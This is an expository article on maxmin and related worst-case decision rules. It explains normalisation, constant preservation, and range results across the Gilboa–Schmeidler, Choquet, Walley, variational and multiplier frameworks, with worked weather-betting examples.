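# Normalisation and continuity conditions in worst-case decision theory

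## Worst-case choice and what normalisation means

Worst-case decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot settle on one probability for each event. The agent keeps a set of probability distributions and values each option by its lowest expected payoff across the set. It then chooses the option with the highest such value, a rule that economists call maxmin expected utility. People often picture the rule by imagining an adversary who sees the agent's choice and then picks the distribution in the set that is worst for the agent.

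Normalisation conditions keep values of this kind on a known scale, without which they are hard to compare or combine. Continuity conditions limit how far a value can jump when the payoffs, the set of distributions or the agent's behaviour change slightly, and some normalisation results depend on continuity.

### A bet on the weather

Suppose there are two states, rain tomorrow and dry weather tomorrow. A payoff function gives the utility an option yields in each state, here a number between 0 and 1. Economists call the option an act. A bet on rain has the payoff function that is 1 in rain and 0 in dry weather.

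Suppose the agent's evidence puts the chance of rain somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6 and gives no reason to favour one figure in that interval over another. The hypothesis set $C$, the set from which the adversary chooses, then contains one distribution for each chance of rain $p$ from 0.2 to 0.6. The value of a payoff function $f$ is its lower expectation, the lowest expected payoff over the hypothesis set:

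$$V(f) = \min_{p \in C} E_p[f]$$

| Option | Payoff in rain | Payoff if dry | Expected payoff at $p$ | Worst $p$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | 1 | 0 | $p$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bet on dry weather | 0 | 1 | $1-p$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Half a bet on each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | any | 0.5 |
| Uneven bet | 0.5 | 0.7 | $0.7-0.2p$ | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Sure payoff $k$ | $k$ | $k$ | $k$ | any | $k$ |

The first two values add up to 0.6. With a single probability they would add up to 1, because exactly one of the two bets must win. They fall short because the adversary uses a different chance of rain against each bet. Half a bet on each pays 0.5 whether or not it rains, so it is worth 0.5 whatever chance the adversary chooses, compared with an average of 0.3 for the two separate values. The lower expectation is therefore concave in the payoffs rather than linear, meaning that a mixture of two payoff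 functions is worth at least the corresponding average of their values.

Expected payoff is linear in $p$, so its minimum is always at 0.2 or 0.6. A hypothesis set containing only those two probabilities would give every option in the table the same value as the full interval does. For this reason, theorists usually lose nothing by assuming that the set is convex (it contains all mixtures of its members) and closed (it contains its limit points). Levi's term for such a set, when it describes what an agent believes, is "credal set". Walley made these sets the basis of a broad theory of imprecise probability. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) summarises this history. With two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval. For example, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) describes the colour of a ball drawn from an urn by a lowest and a highest probability of red.

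The interval can come from a smoothness condition instead of vague evidence. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* also treats the set of "smooth" distributions as a credal set. A distribution is smooth if its density relative to a fixed base distribution never exceeds $1/\sigma$. If the base distribution gives rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each and $\sigma$ is 5/6, neither can have a probability above 0.6, so the chance of rain lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

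### Two origins

The older of the two literatures is in economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper published in 1989, started from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People tend to be indifferent between the colours within each urn, yet they prefer a bet on the first urn to a bet on the second. No single probability fits this pattern, because red and black in the second urn would both need a probability below one half. A set of probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 does fit if each bet is valued by its lowest probability of winning, which makes a bet on the second urn worth 0.4 and a bet on the first worth 0.5. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a list of axioms that preferences satisfy exactly when they are those of someone who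 maximises such a minimum.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, began the second literature in 2020 as a contribution to learning theory for AI alignment. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, they asked what a learner can still count on when none of its hypotheses describes the true environment exactly. They proposed that a hypothesis may state one property of the environment, such as that every other bit of a sequence is 0, and leave the rest open. Such a hypothesis is a set of distributions. If the true distribution has the stated property, it belongs to the set, so any guarantee against the worst member also holds for it. The objects of the resulting theory are called infradistributions, and according to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* they generalise credal sets. They add to each distribution an offset, which is a payoff that the agent receives in any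 case.

### Policies and environments

Unlike a bet on tomorrow's weather, which is a single choice, Kosoy and Appel's agents act repeatedly, so describing them takes two more terms. A policy is a rule giving the agent's action after every history of actions and observations. An environment is a rule giving the probability of each observation after each such history. A policy and an environment together determine a probability distribution over whole histories, and the payoff function now gives the utility of a history.

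Suppose the agent bets on the weather on two successive days, and its payoff is the share of bets it gets right. One policy bets on dry weather both days. Another, the copying policy, bets on dry weather on the first day, then bets that the second day will have the same weather as the first. Which policy is better depends on what the adversary may choose.

Suppose first that every environment in the hypothesis set has the same chance of rain $p$ on both days, independently, with $p$ between 0.2 and 0.6. Betting on dry weather twice is worth 0.4, as before. The copying policy wins its first bet with probability $1-p$ and its second with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, so its expected payoff is

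$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-p) + p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] = 1 - 1.5p + p^2.$$

This falls throughout the interval and reaches its minimum of 0.46 at $p = 0.6$. Copying is the better policy.

Now suppose the hypothesis set is larger, and the chance of rain on the second day may depend on the first day's weather in any way that keeps it between 0.2 and 0.6. The adversary can set this chance to 0.2 after a wet first day and 0.6 after a dry one. The copying policy's second bet then wins with probability 0.2 after a wet day and 0.4 after a dry one. With the first day's chance of rain at 0.6, the policy's value is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.4) = 0.34$. Betting on dry weather twice is still worth 0.4, so the ranking of the two policies has reversed.

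In both cases the adversary, whom Diffractor and Vanessa call Murphy, picks an environment after seeing the whole policy. The agent need not believe that such an opponent exists. If the true environment belongs to the hypothesis set, the value is a lower bound on the policy's expected payoff, which is often higher. Hypotheses that depend on the policy need a further construction, the belief function, which assigns a set to each policy.

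### Two things called normalisation

The word has two meanings in this subject, and a proof may use both within a few lines.

In one sense, to normalise is to choose the zero and the unit of the utility scale. Utility has no natural zero or unit, any more than temperature does. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, preferences determine the utility function only up to a positive linear transformation, which means that $u$ and $au+b$, with $a > 0$, represent the same preferences. The lower expectation moves along with the scale:

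$$V(af+b) = aV(f)+b \quad \text{for } a > 0.$$

The two weather bets are worth 20 and 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and −0.6 and −0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. The bet on dry weather is worth more on both scales. Authors therefore pick whatever scale suits the proof. Gilboa and Schmeidler pick one that extends below −1 and above 1, which is possible because they assume that the agent is not indifferent between all options. Diffractor and Vanessa scale and shift a bounded utility function so that it lies between 0 and 1. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) also fixes the scale of utility, then obtains an index of certainty equivalents with values between 0 and 1.

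In the other sense, normalisation is a requirement on the decision functional, the rule $I$ that turns each payoff function into one number. The lower expectation $V$ is one such functional among many. The requirement comes in two strengths:

- **Constant preservation:** $I(k) = k$ for every sure payoff $k$ on the scale.
- **Endpoint normalisation:** $I(0) = 0$ and $I(1) = 1$, for payoffs between 0 and 1.

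When economists call a functional normalised, they mean that it preserves constants, assigning each constant its own value. *The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) and *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) both define the word this way for functionals more general than maxmin. Writers on inframeasures use a weaker condition, by analogy with an ordinary probability distribution, and require only that the constants 0 and 1 have expectations 0 and 1.

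Choosing a utility scale does not guarantee either condition. Even if utility runs from 0 to 1, a set containing weightings that each sum to 0.9 instead of 1 can have a minimum of 0.9 for a sure payoff of 1. The lower expectation over probability distributions avoids this because the weights in each distribution add up to 1. Every member of the hypothesis set therefore gives the constant $k$ the expectation $k$, so the minimum is also $k$.

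Constant preservation also carries over to other payoff scales. If a functional preserves every constant between 0 and 1, its counterpart on a scale from −10 to 50 preserves every constant between −10 and 50. Endpoint normalisation guarantees only that the counterpart fixes −10 and 50, and leaves the constants in between open. Endpoint normalisation implies constant preservation if $I$ is also homogeneous or translation invariant. Homogeneity means that multiplying the payoffs by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number, so $I(k) = k\,I(1) = k$ for every positive $k$. Translation invariance means that adding a sure amount $k$ to every payoff adds $k$ to the value, so $I(k) = I(0) + k = k$. The lower expectation has both properties, but many functionals in inframeasure theory have neither.

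### How far a value can stray

Each form of normalisation concerns only sure payoffs, so neither bounds the value of an uncertain option on its own. Monotonicity links uncertain options to sure payoffs by requiring that $I(f) \geq I(g)$ whenever $f$ pays at least as much as $g$ in every state.

**First range result.** *If $I$ is monotone and preserves constants, the value of every payoff function lies between its lowest and its highest payoff.*

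Let $m$ be the lowest payoff of $f$ and $M$ the highest. Monotonicity gives $I(m) \leq I(f) \leq I(M)$. By constant preservation, $I(m) = m$ and $I(M) = M$, so $m \leq I(f) \leq M$. For example, the uneven bet in the table pays 0.5 or 0.7, and its value of 0.58 falls between them.

If the utility scale has no gaps, every option therefore has the same value as some sure payoff. This is why *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* calls a monotone, normalised functional a certainty equivalent. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (2024) uses the same fact in a proof, where the value must lie in the shrunken range of utilities when all payoffs shrink by a common factor.

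Without monotonicity, a rule that preserves constants can value an option below its worst payoff. Suppose an agent thinks rain is exactly as likely as not and values an option by its mean payoff minus twice its standard deviation. This rule preserves constants because sure payoffs have no deviation. A bet that pays 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so its value is −0.5. The rule therefore ranks the bet below a sure payoff of 0, which violates monotonicity because the bet never pays less than 0.

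**Second range result.** *If $I$ is monotone and satisfies endpoint normalisation, every payoff function with payoffs between 0 and 1 has a value between 0 and 1.*

The proof is the same with 0 and 1 in place of $m$ and $M$. Since $0 \leq f \leq 1$ in every state, $0 = I(0) \leq I(f) \leq I(1) = 1$. The conclusion is weaker because 0 and 1 are the only constants at which we know the value of $I$.

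A rule can be monotone and fix 0 and 1 but still value a bet outside the range of its payoffs. Two modified rules for the weather bets do this. The first squares the lower expectation. It values the uneven bet at $0.58^2$, or about 0.34, although the bet never pays less than 0.5. The second doubles the lower expectation and caps the result at 1, so that $I(f) = \min(1, 2V(f))$. It values the uneven bet at 1, although the bet never pays more than 0.7, and it gives the same value to a sure payoff of 0.5 as to a sure payoff of 1.

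Inframeasure theory excludes the squaring rule because it requires functionals to be concave. Concavity and endpoint normalisation together give $I(k) \geq k\,I(1) + (1-k)\,I(0) = k$ for any sure payoff $k$ between 0 and 1, since $k$ is a mixture of the constants 1 and 0. With monotonicity, the value of an option is never below its lowest payoff. The value can still exceed the highest payoff, as it does under the doubling rule, which is concave and satisfies the other conditions too.

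## How preference axioms keep values within the range of the payoffs

The first range result needs a functional that is monotone and preserves constants. Economists usually impose axioms on an agent's preferences between options and construct the functional from those preferences, rather than assuming the two properties outright. They can then tell which properties follow from the axioms and which depend only on how the theorist writes the values down.

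### The Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's set-up, an act assigns to each state a lottery with known probabilities. A bet on rain might give a prize if it rains and a coin toss for the same prize if it stays dry. Lotteries make it easy to mix acts. The mixture $\alpha F + (1-\alpha)H$ is the act that gives, in each state, the lottery of $F$ with probability $\alpha$ and the lottery of $H$ otherwise. A constant act gives the same lottery $x$ in every state. Write $F \succsim H$ if the agent likes $F$ at least as much as $H$, $F \succ H$ if the agent strictly prefers $F$, and $F \sim H$ if the agent is indifferent. The axioms are:

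1. **Weak order.** The agent can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive: if $F \succsim H$ and $H \succsim K$, then $F \succsim K$.
2. **Certainty independence.** Mixing two acts with the same constant act never changes their order: $F \succ H$ exactly when $\alpha F + (1-\alpha)x \succ \alpha H + (1-\alpha)x$, for every constant $x$ and every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1.
3. **Continuity.** If $F \succ H \succ K$, some mixture of $F$ and $K$ is better than $H$ and some other mixture of them is worse.
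4. **Monotonicity.** If $F(s) \succsim H(s)$ in every state $s$, then $F \succsim H$.
5. **Uncertainty aversion.** If $F \sim H$, then $\alpha F + (1-\alpha)H \succsim F$.
6. **Non-degeneracy.** The agent strictly prefers some act to some other act.

Expected utility with a single probability needs a stronger version of the second axiom, in which any act can replace the constant $x$. *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) shows a problem with this version, using an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. An agent may prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefer an even mixture of bets on blue and yellow to an even mixture of bets on red and yellow.

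The maxmin rule produces this pattern. If the chance of blue can range from 0 to 2/3, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on blue is worth 0. The blue–yellow mixture pays one half whenever the ball is not red, so it is worth 1/3. The red–yellow mixture pays one half unless the ball is blue, so it is worth 1/6. The bet on yellow hedges the bet on blue, because one wins where the other loses. A constant act cannot hedge anything, since it gives the same lottery in every state. Certainty independence therefore allows hedging to affect preferences, and uncertainty aversion makes the agent favour it.

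### From preferences to a functional

On constant acts, certainty independence is the ordinary independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The agent therefore ranks lotteries by an affine utility function $u$, meaning that the utility of a mixture is the average of its components' utilities, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture. The payoff function $f$ of an act $F$ gives the utility of the act's lottery in each state, $f(s) = u(F(s))$.

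The next step is to find a sure equivalent for each act. An act gives only finitely many lotteries, so one of them is the best and one is the worst. By monotonicity, the act ranks between these two, or level with one of them. Because preferences are continuous, the agent is indifferent between the act and some mixture of the two lotteries. For example, the uneven bet on the weather pays 0.5 in rain and 0.7 if dry. The agent with chances of rain from 0.2 to 0.6 is indifferent between this bet and a mixture that gives the better lottery with probability 0.4, which has utility $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.58$.

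Call the sure equivalent $x_F$, and define

$$I(f) = u(x_F), \qquad \text{where } x_F \sim F.$$

Monotonicity makes this definition sound, since two acts with the same payoff function must be equally good. It also makes $I$ monotone. A constant act is its own sure equivalent, so $I(k) = k$ for every sure payoff $k$. By the first range result, every value lies between the lowest and the highest payoff.

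The argument so far has not used uncertainty aversion, and it has used certainty independence only for lotteries. Values therefore stay within the range of the payoffs even without the full maxmin theory. The agent only has to rank sure payoffs by their utility, respect monotonicity and have a sure equivalent for every act.

### How much is a choice of representation

Preferences fix the order of the acts, and many functionals give the same order. If $I$ represents an agent's preferences, so does $\varphi(I)$ for any strictly increasing function $\varphi$. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, the squaring rule ranks every pair of options exactly as the lower expectation does. An agent who follows it is still indifferent between the uneven bet and a sure 0.58, but the rule assigns both a value of about 0.34 instead of 0.58.

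Any functional $J$ that represents the preferences can be relabelled so that it preserves constants, meaning that it assigns each sure payoff $k$ the value $k$. Let $\varphi(k) = J(k)$ be the original value of a sure payoff $k$. If the agent strictly prefers a larger sure payoff to a smaller one, $\varphi$ is strictly increasing and has an inverse. Then $\varphi^{-1}(J(f))$ is the certainty equivalent of $f$, in utility terms, and it preserves constants. Two functionals that preserve constants and rank all acts in the same way must be identical, because both give the certainty equivalent.

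Relabelling cannot repair some other failures. The capped doubling rule describes an agent who is indifferent between a sure 0.5 and a sure 1, so no relabelling can recover the original utility scale. Relabelling also cannot repair the rule that subtracts two standard deviations from the mean, because the agent's choices themselves violate monotonicity.

Constant preservation is partly a convention of reporting each act's value as the equivalent sure payoff. It also involves a substantive claim about preferences, namely that such a payoff exists and lies between the act's worst and best payoffs.

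### What certainty independence adds

Certainty independence determines how values change when all payoffs shrink or shift. Let $F$ have payoff function $f$, let $y$ be its sure equivalent, and let $z$ be a lottery with utility 0. Since $F \sim y$, certainty independence gives

$$\alpha F + (1-\alpha)z \sim \alpha y + (1-\alpha)z.$$

The payoff function on the left is $\alpha f$, and the utility on the right is $\alpha I(f)$, so $I(\alpha f) = \alpha I(f)$, which is homogeneity. If $z$ has utility $k$ instead of 0, an equal mixture gives $I(\tfrac12 f + \tfrac12 k) = \tfrac12 I(f) + \tfrac12 k$. Doubling both sides and applying homogeneity gives $I(f+k) = I(f) + k$, which is translation invariance.

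Uncertainty aversion now makes $I$ concave. If $f$ and $h$ have the same value, the axiom implies that their mixture is worth at least as much. If $h$ is worth less than $f$, we can add the difference to $h$ as a sure payoff, apply the axiom, and then subtract what this payoff contributed to the mixture. By translation invariance, adding or subtracting a sure payoff changes the value by exactly that amount.

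For each payoff function $f$ with a positive value, Gilboa and Schmeidler construct a probability $P_f$ that gives $f$ an expected payoff of exactly $I(f)$ and every other payoff function $h$ an expected payoff of at least $I(h)$. They start with two sets. The first contains every payoff function worth more than 1, and the second contains all mixtures of functions that never exceed 1 with functions that never exceed $f/I(f)$. The properties just derived imply that nothing in the second set is worth more than 1, so the sets do not overlap. Because both sets are also convex, a plane separates them, and this plane corresponds to a linear functional $L$ that is at least 1 on the first set and at most 1 on the second.

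Normalisation then makes $L$ a probability. The constant 1 belongs to the second set, so $L(1) \leq 1$. Constants slightly above 1 are worth slightly more than 1, so they belong to the first set, which gives $L(1) \geq 1$. The weights in $L$ therefore add up to 1. Gilboa and Schmeidler also show that none of them is negative.

For the bet on rain, $I(f) = 0.2$, and $f/I(f)$ pays 5 in rain and 0 otherwise. The plane goes through that payoff function and the constant 1. The weights that give both of them an expectation of 1 are 0.2 for rain and 0.8 for dry weather, which is the distribution the adversary uses against the bet. Repeating the construction for every payoff function with a positive value and taking all mixtures and limits produces a closed, convex set $C$ with

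$$I(f) = \min_{p \in C} E_p[f].$$

Non-degeneracy makes this set unique.

With the other axioms, uncertainty aversion makes an act's value its lowest expected payoff over a set of probabilities, but values stay within the range of the payoffs even without it. Ghirardato and colleagues keep the other axioms and obtain a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected payoffs over a set of probabilities. The weight on the lowest is between 0 and 1 and may differ from act to act. A sure payoff of $k$ has expectation $k$ under every probability, so the weighted average is also $k$.

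### Capacities in place of probabilities

Schmeidler's *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989) takes another route to similar values. Independence there applies only to comonotonic acts. Two acts are comonotonic if they never rank two states in opposite orders, so that neither can hedge the other. From this axiom and the usual ones, Schmeidler derived a single measure of belief that need not be additive. Such a measure is called a capacity. It assigns a number $v(A)$ to each event $A$, and a larger event never has a smaller number. Its normalisation conditions are

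$$v(\emptyset) = 0, \qquad v(S) = 1,$$

where $\emptyset$ is the impossible event and $S$ is the set of all states.

The Choquet integral computes expected payoffs from a capacity by adding up layers. For payoffs between 0 and 1, it is

$$I(f) = \int_0^1 v(f \geq t)\,dt,$$

where $v(f \geq t)$ is the capacity of the event that the payoff is at least $t$. Let rain have capacity 0.2 and dry weather capacity 0.4, and consider an option that pays 0.9 in rain and 0.3 if dry. The agent receives the first 0.3 in either case, and this layer counts in full. The next 0.6 arrives only in rain, so it contributes $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. The value is 0.42. Maxmin over chances of rain from 0.2 to 0.6 gives the same figure, because the lowest expected payoff is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.42$.

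The two conditions on $v$ fix the two ends of the scale. For a sure payoff of 1, every layer has the capacity of the whole space. If that capacity were 0.9, a sure 1 would be worth 0.9 and a sure $k$ would be worth $0.9k$. For a sure payoff of 0, every layer above 0 has the capacity of the impossible event. If that capacity were 0.1, a sure 0 would be worth 0.1. When the impossible event has capacity 0, a total capacity of 0.9 only rescales the values. Dividing every capacity by 0.9 divides every value by 0.9, which restores $I(k) = k$ and leaves all rankings unchanged.

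The agreement with maxmin holds whenever the capacity is convex, which means that

$$v(A \cup B) + v(A \cap B) \geq v(A) + v(B).$$

Gilboa and Schmeidler recall from Schmeidler's earlier work that the Choquet integral is then the minimum expected payoff over the core of $v$, the set of probabilities that give every event at least its capacity. In the weather example, the core consists of the distributions that give rain a chance of at least 0.2 and dry weather a chance of at least 0.4, so the chance of rain ranges over the interval from 0.2 to 0.6.

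With more than two states, a capacity can lose information about the set of priors. Suppose tomorrow may be dry, rainy or snowy, and the set contains the distributions (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and their mixtures. An option pays 0.5 if dry, 0 in rain and 1 in snow. Its expected payoffs under the two distributions are 0.5 and 0.6, so maxmin values it at 0.5. Let the capacity of each event be its lowest probability in the set. Snow then has capacity 0.2 and "dry or snowy" has capacity 0.7, so the Choquet value is $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.45$. The capacity's core also contains (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which satisfies the bound for every event but is not in the original set. Both rules preserve constants and keep the value between 0 and 1, but they represent different preferences.

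### Walley's coherence condition

Walley reached nearly the same functionals by considering prices. A lower prevision $\underline{P}(f)$ is the highest price, in units of utility, that an agent is willing to pay for the payoff function $f$. On a linear space of bounded payoff functions, it is coherent if it is homogeneous, is never below the lowest payoff of $f$, and satisfies $\underline{P}(f+h) \geq \underline{P}(f) + \underline{P}(h)$. An agent who would pay 0.7 for a bet on rain and 0.5 for a bet on dry weather breaks the last condition, because the two bets together pay 1 and cost 1.2. The three conditions imply constant preservation. Homogeneity gives $\underline{P}(0) = 0$, so $\underline{P}(f) + \underline{P}(-f) \leq 0$. Since $\underline{P}(-f)$ is at least minus the highest payoff of $f$, $\underline{P}(f)$ is at most that highest payoff. The lowest and highest payoffs of a sure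 $k$ are both $k$, so its price must be $k$. As in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, a coherent lower prevision is also a minimum expectation over a closed, convex set of finitely additive probabilities. However, a preference theorist can treat a value of 0.9 for a sure 1 as another way of writing 1, whereas Walley's values are prices, so by his standard someone who will pay at most 0.9 for a sure 1 makes a mistake.

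### Charging the adversary for its choice

Maxmin treats the members of the hypothesis set equally and ignores everything else. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replaced this sharp boundary with a cost $c(p)$ on the adversary's choice of distribution:

$$I(f) = \min_p \left( E_p[f] + c(p) \right).$$

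The minimum now runs over all distributions. The adversary may pick an implausible one, but doing so incurs a large penalty, which is added to the agent's value. Maxmin is the case in which the penalty is 0 inside the hypothesis set and infinite outside it.

The axioms are those of Gilboa and Schmeidler, except that weak certainty independence replaces certainty independence. *The Structure of Variational Preferences*, by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, compares the two. If an agent prefers $\alpha F + (1-\alpha)x$ to $\alpha H + (1-\alpha)x$, certainty independence requires the preference to hold when both the constant $x$ and the weight $\alpha$ change, while the weak form requires it to hold only when $x$ changes. The functional $I$ therefore remains translation invariant but may lose homogeneity, so the agent's attitude to a bet can depend on the size of the stake.

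A cost is grounded if its minimum is 0. For a sure payoff $k$, the expectation is $k$ under every distribution, so

$$I(k) = k + \min_p c(p).$$

The functional preserves constants exactly when the cost is grounded, meaning that its minimum is zero. If the minimum cost were 0.1 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, a sure payoff of 0.95 would be worth 1.05, more than the best payoff on the scale. Subtracting 0.1 from the cost of every distribution would correct this without changing the agent's choices, because it lowers the value of every option by 0.1. For a single agent with a single cost function, grounding is therefore another convention that makes each option's value equal to its certainty equivalent.

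A bounded utility scale leaves more freedom in the cost than grounding removes. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that when utility is bounded, many grounded costs may represent the same preferences, and that they all lie between a smallest and a largest one. The smallest is

$$c^\star(p) = \sup_f \left( I(f) - E_p[f] \right).$$

For the weather bets with payoffs between 0 and 1, the largest penalty function is 0 when the chance of rain $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.6, and infinite elsewhere. The smallest is also 0 in that interval, but it is $0.2 - p$ below the interval and $p - 0.6$ above it. Under the smallest penalty, the adversary can choose $p = 0$ against the bet on rain, but this adds 0.2 to the expected payoff of 0, so the bet is still worth 0.2. If utility is unbounded, the adversary can gain by leaving the interval at any finite penalty when the stakes are large enough, so the unique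 penalty function is infinite outside the interval.

Laeven and Stadje (2026), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, combine costs with non-additive weights. They note that the earlier theories treat known probabilities as expected utility does, and so cannot account for the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between lotteries that violates expected utility. They distort known probabilities with a weighting function and add a cost for unknown ones. A sure payoff keeps its utility if the weighting function leaves the probabilities 0 and 1 unchanged and the cost is grounded.

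### Relative entropy as a cost

Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences are the variational preferences that macroeconomists use most. The agent has a reference distribution $q$ but does not fully trust it. The cost of another distribution $p$ is $\theta R(p\,\|\,q)$, where $R$ is relative entropy, a measure of how far $p$ departs from $q$:

$$R(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s) \ln \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

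The cost is 0 when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so it is grounded. The parameter $\theta$ measures trust in $q$. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2007) gives axioms that single out multiplier preferences within variational preferences. It describes the cost as one that "Nature" incurs by moving away from the reference distribution $q$.

Take a coin whose reference distribution is fair, and a bet that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails. If the adversary sets the chance of heads to $p$, the agent's value is

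$$p + \theta\left[\,p\ln(2p) + (1-p)\ln(2(1-p))\,\right].$$

Setting the derivative to 0 gives $1 + \theta \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0$, so $p = 1/(1+e^{1/\theta})$. With $\theta = 1$, the adversary lowers the chance of heads from 0.5 to about 0.27. The penalty for this change is about 0.11, so the bet is worth about 0.27 + 0.11 = 0.38.

| $\theta$ | Chance of heads the adversary picks | Cost | Value of the bet |
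|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.164 | 0.283 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.380 |
| 5 | 0.450 | 0.025 | 0.475 |

As $\theta$ grows, the value approaches 0.5, the expected payoff under the reference distribution. As $\theta$ shrinks, it approaches 0, the lowest payoff, but never falls below it.

Strzalecki uses a general formula for the minimum, which yields these values directly:

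$$I(f) = -\theta \ln E_q\left[e^{-f/\theta}\right].$$

An agent who maximises $E_q[-e^{-f/\theta}]$ makes the same choices, because the logarithmic formula ranks bets in the same order. But this expectation values the coin bet at about −0.68, although the bet never pays less than 0. A sure payoff of 0.38 gets the same value, so the logarithmic formula converts −0.68 into the bet's certainty equivalent, 0.38.

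The coin bet also shows how this agent violates certainty independence. With $\theta = 1$, the agent prefers a sure 0.4 to the bet, which is worth about 0.38. Now mix both options equally with a sure payoff of 0. The sure option becomes 0.2, while the bet pays 0.5 on heads and is worth about 0.22, so the agent prefers the bet. Mixing both equally with a sure payoff of 1 instead gives 0.7 for the sure option and about 0.72 for the bet. The agent still prefers the bet, as weak certainty independence requires when the constant changes but the weight does not.

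Hansen and Sargent also studied a version with a limit in place of the penalty, in which the adversary may choose any distribution whose relative entropy is at most $\eta$. This is ordinary maxmin. If $\eta$ is 0.111, the lowest permitted chance of heads is again about 0.27, so the bet is worth 0.27. The multiplier value is higher because it adds the adversary's penalty of 0.11.

An observer can infer $\theta$ from choices between bets with known and unknown odds. An agent with $\theta = 1$ values a bet on a known fair lottery at 0.5, and a bet on an urn of unknown composition at 0.38 if the reference distribution is even. A larger gap indicates less trust in that distribution. Strzalecki shows that the gap is not observable without lotteries that have known odds. Without such lotteries, an agent with utility $-e^{-x}$ for money $x$ and complete trust in $q$ chooses exactly as an agent with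 utility $x$ and $\theta = 1$. Constant preservation holds for both agents, each on its own utility scale, so an observer cannot use it to determine which scale is right.

### Costs that depend on the level of payoffs

Translation invariance is a strong requirement. Xue (2017), in *Preferences with changing ambiguity aversion*, cites experimental evidence that people become less averse to ambiguity when the baseline payoff of an option rises. A more general class of uncertainty-averse preferences allows for this. Its representation, which Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Montrucchio introduced in 2011, is

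$$I(f) = \min_p G(E_p[f], p).$$

The function $G(t, p)$ gives the value that results when the adversary chooses $p$ and the expected payoff is $t$. Variational preferences are the case $G(t,p) = t + c(p)$. A sure payoff $t$ has the expectation $t$ under every distribution, so $I$ preserves constants exactly when

$$\inf_p G(t,p) = t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Groundedness is this condition applied to $t + c(p)$. In general, the adversary's cost schedule may vary with $t$, and its minimum must be zero at every level of $t$.

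For an example without translation invariance, consider a fair coin and an agent who averages the square roots of the two payoffs and squares the result. The corresponding function is

$$G(t,p) = \frac{t}{4p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the chance of heads. Its minimum is at $p = \tfrac12$ and equals $t$, so the condition holds. A bet that pays 0.64 on heads and 0.04 on tails is worth $\left(\tfrac12 \times 0.8 + \tfrac12 \times 0.2\right)^2 = 0.25$. The adversary reaches this value by setting the chance of heads to 0.2, where the expected payoff is 0.16 and $G$ is $0.16/0.64$. Adding a sure 0.36 to both payoffs raises the value to about 0.67, an increase of 0.42. The agent discounts the same uncertainty less when the baseline is higher. Xue proves that this pattern corresponds to $G(t,p) - t$ never falling as $t$ rises, and here the difference is proportional to $t$.

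Xue also studies a rule that takes the minimum expected payoff over a neighbourhood of a set of priors, where the size of the neighbourhood depends on the act. An agent who uses this rule can be cautious about one act and bold about another. Each neighbourhood contains only probabilities, so the value of an act always stays within the range of its payoffs.

### A separate cost at each model

A forecaster may have several models of the weather and suspect that all of them are wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions Under Model Misspecification*, extend maxmin to such an agent. The agent posits a set $Q$ of "structured" models, which have some scientific or practical motivation, and also guards against distributions outside the set. In an earlier version under the same title, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) write the value as

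$$I_Q(f) = \min_p \left( E_p[f] + \min_{q \in Q} c(p,q) \right).$$

The cost $c(p,q)$ is 0 if $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so the cost is grounded at each model $q$. The adversary can use any model in $Q$ at zero cost. For a model $p$ outside $Q$, the cost is the smallest value of $c(p,q)$ over all $q$ in $Q$. If every model outside $Q$ has infinite cost, the rule is maxmin over $Q$.

Suppose the agent has one forecast with a 0.2 chance of rain and another with a 0.6 chance, and let the cost be relative entropy with $\theta = 1$. The bet on rain is worth about 0.14, compared with 0.2 under maxmin, and the bet on dry weather about 0.29, compared with 0.4. The uneven bet's value falls only from 0.58 to about 0.575, because its two payoffs are close together and the adversary gains little by distorting the forecasts. Half a bet on each is still worth 0.5.

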